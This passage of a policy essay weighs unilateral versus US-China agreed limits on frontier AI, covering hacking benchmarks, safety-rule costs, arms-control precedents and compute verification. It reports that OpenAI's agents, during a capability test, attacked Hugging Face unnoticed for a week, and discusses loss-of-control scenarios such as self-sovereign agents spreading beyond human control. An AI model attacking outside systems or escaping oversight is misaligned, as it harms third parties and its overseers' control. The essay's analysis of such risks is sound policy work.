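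Moonshot's experience shows how hard it is to remove hacking ability from a model before publishing it. The company took dangerous hacking material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and estimated that this lowered the model's hacking score by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, up from 33 for its predecessor, apparently because better general coding data also improved its hacking. Colville concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that filtering slows the gain in hacking ability but doesn't stop it. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November. By its account, the model was only three points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark.

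One benchmark can overstate a model's ability, and US government testers estimated that the earlier GLM-5.3 was about four months behind American models in hacking. Four months is still short enough that an American limit on access should start when a model is finished. Otherwise, defenders would lose part of their head start while people negotiate over who may use the model.

American law could also restrict Chinese models inside the United States. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration currently exempts Chinese open-weight models from its framework for frontier models, while it has held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Ending the exemption might keep Chinese models out of American companies' products, but a hacker abroad could still download them.

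### What defenders could do in half a year

The most valuable use of the time is to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and given it to selected organisations for defensive work. Chinese companies can do something similar. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra tests and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model.

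Defenders can also prepare to respond faster. Hugging Face used one AI system to detect the July intrusion and others to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. It then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It advises having a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", as quoted by SC Media, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

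An American company needed a Chinese model to investigate an attack by another American company's agents. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, takes this as a warning against banning Chinese models outright. David Sacks drew a broader lesson in July, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

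Sacks has a point about abilities that are already free to download, because limiting those gives defenders no head start and can leave them worse equipped than their attackers. His argument doesn't cover abilities that only American models have, which would be the main target of a limit on access. For those, Hugging Face's difficulty shows that approved defenders need versions of the models without the safeguards that hinder their work.

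Many organisations should start with basic security. AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in that and in AI-assisted defence. A software company can fix a program and distribute the update within weeks, but a hospital or water company with old equipment may need years to replace it. Half a year of warning would therefore help most where someone can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everybody.

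A limit in one country would help much less against biological weapons than against hacking. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models' biological abilities to become dangerous soon after their hacking abilities. Governments could use a six-month delay to tighten checks on who may order synthetic DNA, but they couldn't develop, test and manufacture vaccines against unknown diseases in that time. An agreement that keeps dangerous abilities out of all published models is therefore more valuable for biology than for hacking.

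### Rules that cost almost nothing

Many of the rules that would make American laboratories safer cost so little that China's behaviour hardly matters. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued this in 2025 about California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal. These measures would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies and the rules they set for their models, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, report bad results to the government and not punish whistleblowers.

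He estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of two nonprofits that already did such tests. He put METR's annual budget at about $5 million and Apollo Research's at $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company, which pays higher salaries. Training a next-generation model would cost perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add a thousandth at most. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, so he used the 1 per cent mentioned earlier. His other 1 per cent was for outside audits and chips that report their location. With 2 per cent added to its costs, a country that could have trained a model ten times larger than its rival's could train one about 9.8 times larger.

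Alexander also considers that he may be wrong by a factor of ten. Using the earlier conversion from compute to months, a 10 per cent increase in cost would shorten the American lead by about two weeks. Ten regulations of that kind would double the cost and shorten the lead by 3.25 months, half of its present length, so he is right to concede that such costs could together decide a close race. But no law he discusses would add nearly that much. Illinois has already passed one of the requirements he expected to come later, independent audits of frontier models, which will take effect in January 2028.

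He gives several reasons why such rules might even help the United States in the race. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models, and the security measures that contain an AI system also keep out Chinese spies. If the United States takes safety seriously, that might strengthen the Chinese officials who want China to do the same. Modest rules now could also prevent a disaster that would lead to much harsher rules.

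It is more certain that the rules are affordable than that they would do enough good. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of dangerous abilities, a kind of test these laws require. A testing rule that doesn't also require secure conditions could make such accidents more frequent. Protection for whistleblowers might have helped the team that saw the warning signs in May, but OpenAI describes a failure to pass on and understand information, and doesn't suggest that anyone was afraid to speak. A requirement to monitor agents during tests would have addressed the problem more directly. Monitoring would use some compute, but probably far less than training.

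None of this applies to caps on training. A company under a testing rule pays for the tests and carries on, but a cap is meant to slow progress, even if it is cheap to enforce. By the same calculation, halving research compute would shorten the lead roughly 30 times as much as Alexander's 2 per cent. Alexander himself writes that China would become a relevant objection if rules were strict enough to slow American AI substantially, and that most people who want a pause want one that binds both countries.

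Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument addresses a halt in training. To extend it to a rule on testing or whistleblowers, he would need to explain how a cost of 1 or 2 per cent could lose the race, which he did not do in that remark.

### Dominance

If the danger is that China will use AI to dominate other countries, only its position relative to the United States matters. A limit that slows American companies can reduce this danger only by making their models harder to steal. Half a year matters against hackers because it gives defenders more time, while in a contest for power it is the lead one side has over the other.

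Armed forces usually need years to buy new systems and learn to use them, so a six-month lead may bring little power unless AI begins to improve itself quickly. An official who expects this has equally good reasons to reject a strict cap on one country alone and to want the limits on automated research described earlier.

Some dangers of dominance arise at home. Katzke and Futerman raised one of them, that the few people running a powerful American system could seize power. Rules on disclosure, outside evaluators and whistleblowers would make this harder, whatever China does. People who want an American lead in order to protect democracy should value these rules for the same reason.

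### Would a Chinese lead be worse than an uncontrolled American system?

Johnson's argument depends on its third premise, that a Chinese lead would cancel or outweigh the safety gained. Some people accept or reject this premise depending on whether they fear Chinese rule or runaway AI more.

People who are more afraid of a Chinese lead usually start with the risk that authoritarian rule could become permanent. Authoritarian governments have always depended on many police, censors and soldiers who might one day refuse orders. AI could do much of that work and never refuse, so a government with the best AI might never lose power and might impose its terms on other countries. The Center for American Progress, which favours talks with Beijing, describes China as the top exporter of surveillance equipment. An American system, by contrast, might well stay under control, and American courts, journalists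 and elections would give people a chance to correct mistakes.

Opponents of a one-country limit can also argue that the world would still risk losing control of AI if China took the lead. If Chinese laboratories have less compute for safety and reach the same abilities a few months later, the world would face both a Chinese lead and the danger of losing control. This seems to me the strongest part of their case, because it holds even for someone who cares only about runaway AI.

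Those who worry more about an uncontrolled system reply that building it in America wouldn't protect Americans, who would suffer from it as much as anyone. Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Other countries can deter a hostile government or bargain with it, and governments change over time. Nobody knows how to bargain with such agents, or whether anyone could shut them down. People who hold this view therefore think the world would have a better chance of recovering from a bad political outcome than from a loss of control over AI.

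The Chinese Communist Party also has a selfish reason to be careful with AI. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Party's rule. It thinks Chinese leaders probably worry more about an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors than about their own labs. People who believe the Party cares only about power have all the more reason to expect it to guard against a rogue AI. But officials who fear punishment for bad news may hide the first signs of trouble, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl accident.

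The two sides could agree about which outcome is worse and still disagree about a limit, because the probabilities matter as much. Suppose a limit lowers the chance that anyone loses control of AI by *x* percentage points and raises the chance of Chinese dominance by *y* points, and that dominance is *h* times as bad as losing control. The limit does more good than harm if

*x* > *h* × *y*.

If a limit cuts the chance of losing control from 20 to 10 per cent but adds 5 points to the chance of Chinese dominance, it is worth having unless dominance is more than twice as bad as losing control. If it cuts the chance of losing control from 2 to 1 per cent and still adds 5 points to the chance of dominance, it is worth having only if dominance is less than a fifth as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should therefore accept the limit in the first case and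 refuse it in the second.

*x* has to include accidents in China. If an American halt let a Chinese laboratory run the same risk six months later, *x* would be close to zero, apart from whatever researchers had learned in the meantime. *y* is close to zero for a rule on monitoring or outside evaluators, so such a rule passes the test under almost any view of China. The third premise is therefore plausible for a deep and lasting cap on training, if the lead would bring dominance, but very weak for rules that don't change the lead.

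### Two earlier limits

Both sides sometimes look to arms control for precedents. The favourite example of a limit that worked without every country is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but France and China refused to join. The treaty remained in force even though China exploded its first bomb the following year and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

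The test ban treaty held with both leading nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, as members. France and China stayed out, but they were so far behind that nothing they tested could threaten the American or Soviet position. In AI, China is the second power and only months behind, so a limit without it would be closest to a test ban without the Soviet Union. The treaty is a good precedent for an American and Chinese agreement that leaves out smaller AI powers, but a poor one for a limit that leaves out China.

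The 1963 test ban treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, a narrower achievement than slowing the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to test underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. But fallout came from the tests themselves, and the two countries responsible for most of it had stopped testing in the atmosphere. The remaining French and Chinese tests did much less damage. Accidents during AI development are similar, since each developer that takes precautions removes its own share of the danger. The comparison is limited, though, because one escaped system could do harm far out of proportion to its developer's share.

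President Kennedy had taken a small step alone before the treaty. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't, and the three governments signed the treaty in August. Talks had been under way for years, so his announcement alone doesn't explain the treaty. The United States risked little, because it could resume testing if the Soviet Union did.

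In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the United States destroyed its stocks but kept its defensive research. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it then secretly expanded its own programme, using a network of supposedly civilian institutes as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia did not admit that the programme had violated the convention until 1992.

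People who favour a one-sided limit can point out that the United States gave up biological weapons alone under Nixon, and that the Biological Weapons Convention followed soon afterwards. Their opponents can reply that the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept its weapons programme. A signature proves little when nobody may inspect, which is why verification matters so much to any agreement on AI.

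Neither lesson shows how much a country would lose by capping AI alone. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his advisers considered of little military use to a country with nuclear arms, so the United States kept its deterrent even though the Soviets cheated. American officials see frontier AI as a main source of future power, and a Chinese government that cheated might gain much more than the Soviets did. Nixon's decision is more like renouncing one dangerous use of AI, such as help with making biological weapons, which the United States could give up with little loss whether or not China did the same.

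One argument from that time applies fairly well to AI. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, warned that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Chinese developers learn from American models in much the same way, even if they learn only that something is possible. A limit also reduces the risk of accidents at home. The accident in the Soviet programme at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, and the United States had removed that risk from its laboratories ten years earlier without any other country's agreement.

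## What an agreement with China would require

Johnson's argument is a reason for having no limit only if the United States cannot get an agreement that also binds China. Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, but neither promised to slow down. A deal that slowed both countries would have to settle who stays ahead, and each side would need a way to check on the other.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

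At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, according to *Tug-of-War*, an August newsletter article from AI Central. The planned agenda covered the risks of frontier models and ways to keep those models from non-state actors. Before the talks, Washington floated the modest idea that American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress.

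Xi visited Washington in late September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the talks to systems beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications.

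The White House did not say when the channel would open. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. A government can only warn of incidents it knows about, and OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. The channel will therefore be of little use unless each country also requires its companies to monitor their models and report what they find.

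In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two countries to exchange testing methods, but that exchange would not oblige either country to use them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported a more general call by Xi to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

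The agreement resembles one that Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which said that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that accord as a starting point for wider cooperation. A decision to use a nuclear weapon is easy to recognise, but nobody has defined a "major military operation". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

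Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the remarks by Xi that Xinhua published. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that seek to control or suppress AI.

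The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The State Department announced on 12 November that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not confirmed it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). About two weeks before the summit, Trump repeated that Xi was coming (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026).

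None of these arrangements is legally binding. The dialogue and the channel are public commitments, while the understanding on military decisions rests on Bessent's word and the minimum guardrails on Trump's. The record shows that Beijing has been willing to talk about AI risks, but not whether it would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

### Who would stay ahead

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing has taken this position on nuclear weapons. La Opinión reports that China refused to join disarmament talks with Washington and Moscow because its arsenal was considerably smaller. Trump and Johnson have the opposite worry and reject anything that would end the US lead.

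Whether a deal would keep China in second place depends on what the two countries agree to limit. Suppose the best American model is 8.5 points ahead on Epoch's index, or about seven months at the usual rate of improvement of 14.5 points a year.

| What both countries accept | American lead after two years |
|---|---|
| No further progress | 8.5 points |
| Half the present pace | 8.5 points |
| A common ceiling, 10 points above today's best American model | none |

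Halving the pace of development in both countries would lengthen China's lag from seven months to 14, even though it sounds fair. Under a common ceiling, American developers would reach the ceiling after about eight months and stop there. Chinese developers would reach it about seven months later, if they kept their pace without a leader to follow.

The ceiling is the only one of these designs that lets China's models become as good as America's, and Washington would find it the hardest to accept. The United States would still have more computing power, so it could use its models more widely. Parrack estimates that it could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model as China could.

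Beijing might refuse even that. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, argues that China is closing the gap and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit China just as its advantages become clearer. This is a good argument for a government that expects to win, but a weaker one for a government whose developers depend on American chips and expect their next models to be late.

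Americans often offer Cold War arms control as a model for AI, but it may not appeal to Beijing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts that when the columnist mentioned to a counterpart in Beijing how long the Americans and Soviets had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Trading throttling for pacing

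Goldstein and Salib argue that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be prepared to throttle Chinese AI. The obvious means are chip controls and measures against distillation, which Washington and AI companies already use. In exchange for relief from these, China would pace its development alongside the United States.

The estimates given earlier suggest that carrying out the threat could leave Chinese laboratories roughly 14 to 18 months behind. They are six or seven months behind now, losing every American chip would add about five months, and losing distillation would add another three to six. The total is an upper limit because neither measure would work completely. Chinese leaders who believed the threat would have to choose between racing from well over a year behind and accepting a ceiling that would let them catch up.

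An American government would accept the same trade if it feared losing control of AI more than it valued a longer lead. But effective controls lengthen that lead, which makes racing more attractive to Washington. Officials who care only about staying ahead would keep the controls and refuse the deal. The deal therefore depends on American leaders who take the danger of losing control seriously, and Trump has called that danger a hoax.

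Beijing would also have to believe that the relief would come. A president who promised chips might be unable to deliver them, because Congress could block the sales. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a bill called the AI Overwatch Act, which would give both chambers 30 days to review and possibly block any licence to sell advanced AI chips to a foreign adversary. The bill would also forbid sales of anything more powerful than Nvidia's H200.

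China can make threats too. Liu and Lee (2026) describe in *Strategic Stalemates* how it responded to American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) thinks these restrictions frightened the Trump administration into a milder technology policy. If Washington held back Chinese AI and Beijing cut off rare earths, each would be hurting the other with no prospect of an agreement.

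China could also break the agreement later, using the chips it had received as a reward. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a way to limit this risk. Washington would tie the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own, to keep a fixed American advantage in computing power. The proposal was designed as an export policy, but a negotiator could use it to offer China some chips while keeping the means to respond if China cheated.

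### Leverage or containment

Chip controls give Washington bargaining power only if China can get them lifted by making some concession. So far the US has loosened and tightened them without asking for restraint on AI. When Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, he attached a volume cap and a 25 per cent charge for the Treasury. He doesn't seem to have received anything from China in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), although he had negotiated a trade truce with Xi six weeks earlier. The administration tightened the rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, apparently again without naming a step China could take to reverse this.

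It is also unclear how much the Chinese government, which would be the one signing a treaty, wants the chips. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but their government indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, according to Esposito and Sergi. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders".

In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) argues that tighter export controls help the Chinese state direct its AI industry. Scarcity makes companies more dependent on the government for resources and so gives them more reason to follow its priorities. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China's drive for its own chip supply long predates the American restrictions. If so, lifting the restrictions would not end that drive, and a promise to lift them would be a weaker incentive for China than Americans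 tend to assume.

Chinese commentators constantly cite the controls as evidence of American bad faith, but there is less evidence that the controls have changed Beijing's behaviour. Xi still called for coordination on AI risks after the November rule. However, GZERO Media judges that the administration had designed the rule to avoid antagonising China too much, and the talks in Shenzhen involved no demanding requests. Beijing might react differently if Washington combined harsher controls with a request to slow down.

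The export controls probably give Washington some leverage, since Chinese developers report delays. To use it, officials would have to say which control they would relax and what China would have to do first. If Washington simply wants the largest possible lead, no Chinese concession could be enough, and Beijing is right to call the controls containment.

Controls on rented chips have another drawback. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in Hindustan Times, observes that when Chinese users rented data centres in friendly countries, the United States may have been able to see what went in and out. Cutting off Chinese access to those centres pushes training back into China, where an inspector would need Beijing's permission to see it.

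### Smaller first steps

In September the Center for American Progress proposed five steps that require much less trust than a deal trading chips for limits on the pace of AI development. The dialogue has since put in place some of the mechanisms for these steps but achieved little of their substance.

| Proposed step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in September, details not public |
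| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None announced |
| A regular working group on pacing | A general dialogue, with no announced mandate on pacing |
| A joint declaration that both will publish research on alignment and control | None announced |
| A presidential statement on loss of control | Similar remarks by each side, no joint text announced |

In a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked the United States to distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition. A real limit would depend on defining that distinction. CCTV also said that Washington must first show that any rules bind its own companies, for instance by investigating them and requiring outside audits.

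The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits. That is generous, since the audits don't begin until January 2028 and the federal framework for approving models is still secret. But the condition helps anyone who wants an American rule now, because a law requiring outside audits would address a Chinese demand, even though it would be unilateral when Congress passed it.

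The center also recommends a technical briefing for Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack, with time for questions. It quotes Toner, who thinks that honestly showing what Americans observe and how they respond is "a huge way to influence China". If Chinese leaders regard AI as a normal technology, as Zakaria suggested, a briefing could influence them more than a threat, and it would do the United States little harm beyond some embarrassment.

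The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more sceptical. Its author, a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, thinks Beijing has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety or to keep them. He wrote before the May summit, and nothing binding has come of the talks since. He could be right even if Beijing signs an agreement, since the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and kept its programme. Commitments that an inspector can check are therefore preferable.

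### What inspectors could see

Violations of a limit on large training runs would be easier to detect than violations of the ban on biological weapons, because the equipment is harder to hide. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The chips use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment, and power companies have records of the electricity use.

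The next table shows how long different numbers of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Each chip is assumed to perform 400 trillion useful operations per second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Chips | Power | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months |
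| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month |

A party violating the agreement can use a smaller site, but training would then take longer, leaving more time for the violation to be discovered. Newer chips shorten training, so inspectors would have to measure computing power as well as count chips.

Electricity use and satellite images show that a data centre is busy, but not what it is doing. An agreement would therefore have to require each country to declare its data centres, chips and large training runs. Inspectors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales and electricity use, then visit to count the chips. Smuggling makes this harder because nobody outside China has a complete list of the American chips there. Inspectors would also need to count Huawei's output separately.

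An inspector also has to check that a declared training run is what the developer says it is. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that developers keep regular snapshots of a model during training. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the run and see whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. The inspector could do this in the developer's building, so that the model never leaves. Even so, American companies would be letting in people chosen partly by Beijing, and Chinese companies would be letting in people chosen partly by Washington.

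Some kinds of progress would escape these checks. A developer could spread training over several linked sites, each less conspicuous than a single large site, although a good inventory would still show the total number of chips. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because the model spends much of the process generating answers, which looks from outside like serving customers. A company could therefore claim to be serving customers while it trained a stronger model.

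Better methods are the hardest thing to detect because developing an idea doesn't require a conspicuous power supply. Suppose an agreement capped training at a hundredth of the compute that today's best models needed. By the formula given earlier, if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 13 a year, a developer could reach today's level under the cap in about 21 months. With a factor of 60, it would take 13 or 14 months. Those rates come from years when experiments were unrestricted, and a cap would also slow the experiments that lead to better methods. Even so, the cap would become less restrictive every year unless the countries kept lowering it.

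Inspections don't have to be perfect to make restraint worthwhile. In the earlier stag hunt, America should hold back only if it put the chance of Chinese restraint above 60 per cent. Suppose inspectors catch a Chinese violation with probability *d*, early enough for America to resume the race on equal terms. The required level of trust becomes

*r* > 0.3(1 − *d*) / (0.5 − 0.3*d*).

The threshold falls to 43 per cent if inspectors catch half of all violations in time, and to 23 per cent if they catch four fifths. Timing matters because discovering a training run in its second month is much more useful than discovering a finished model.

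### A draft treaty

In November 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft of a strict agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

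At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would reach the monitored level in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the banned level, so an unmonitored owner could hardly break the ban by accident or in secret. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the ban is set at a twentieth of that. It would halt frontier training, a much stricter limit than the pacing Amodei wants.

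The draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better methods would undermine any cap on compute. The ban addresses this problem in principle, but it is the most difficult part of the agreement to enforce because it requires monitoring researchers as well as counting chips. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would face a First Amendment challenge. The low limit on chips would also bring many universities and small companies under supervision.

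MIRI's team concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist and that new methods of building AI could weaken the agreement. The draft also faces the bargaining problem, because American companies would keep the best existing models and Chinese developers could not train models to match them. This resembles the first row of the table on who would stay ahead. Beijing would sign only if it feared superintelligence more than it disliked staying behind the United States.

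*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that major arms control agreements relied on ceilings, timetables, verification and phased reductions. It argues that a gradual slowdown would avoid the commercial and political shock of a sudden stop. That would make a slowdown easier to sign, but it would also be harder to verify. Inspectors would have to check whether a permitted training run was slightly too big, whereas under a near-total ban any large run is a violation.

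### Limits that depend on the other side

A government can adopt a conditional limit instead of acting alone or waiting for a treaty. Such a limit takes effect or lapses depending on what the other country does. In 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The AI Futures Project's risk limit is also conditional, because assessors would relax it if China accelerated.

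Congress could pass a cap on training that takes effect only once China adopts an equivalent one and accepts inspections. The United States would give up nothing in the meantime. The law would also test Bessent's statement that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress notes that an optimist can read this as meaning that Chinese cooperation would change his mind. The law would turn that reading into a commitment, which Beijing could accept or visibly refuse. The law's weakness is that it would not improve safety until China acted.

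A limit that applies at once and lapses if the lead gets too short does some good immediately. Suppose the lead is 6.5 months, Congress wants to keep at least three, and measurements may be off by two. The limit should lapse when the measured lead falls to five months. If American developers move at half pace and China at full pace, that happens after three months. If China slows to three quarters of its former pace because there is less to copy, the limit lapses after six months. It would delay the frontier by one and a half to three months, which is useful for repairs but far short of Amodei's extra year or two. If China matched the American pace, the limit could stay in force.

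The American lead is a poor trigger if officials measure it from public models. A delay in releasing American models would make the lead appear smaller, and the limit would lapse for no good reason. A Chinese law is easier to observe. For example, the United States might require outside evaluators during training and extend the rule to more of the work as China introduced its own evaluators.

Letting a limit lapse does not undo all of its effects either. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two of its models for about 18 days. Chinese models' share of use by American firms on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from roughly 11 per cent before February to over 30 per cent on a weekly basis, according to the newsletter AI Central. The suspension was only part of the reason, since Chinese models were also much cheaper, but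 the newsletter found that the suspension still affected the market after it ended.

Making American limits conditional on Chinese restraint also matters for bargaining. ChinaTalk thinks America can tolerate slowing down alone, but if Beijing believes this will happen, it has less reason to give up anything in return. Washington could adopt less burdensome rules, such as audits, unconditionally and attach the condition only to the more burdensome ones.

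Controls on the release of dangerous models are the most promising place to start, because both governments are already moving towards them. MacCarthy sees the dialogue as a way out of the escalating contest between them. China could promise to keep its planned export ban on hacking tools for as long as the United States kept its limits on releasing models with strong hacking abilities, and the United States could make the same promise in return. Outsiders don't need to enter a data centre to check whether a company has published a model's weights. These promises would not slow training, but they would give both governments some experience of keeping a limit that depends on the other side keeping its own.
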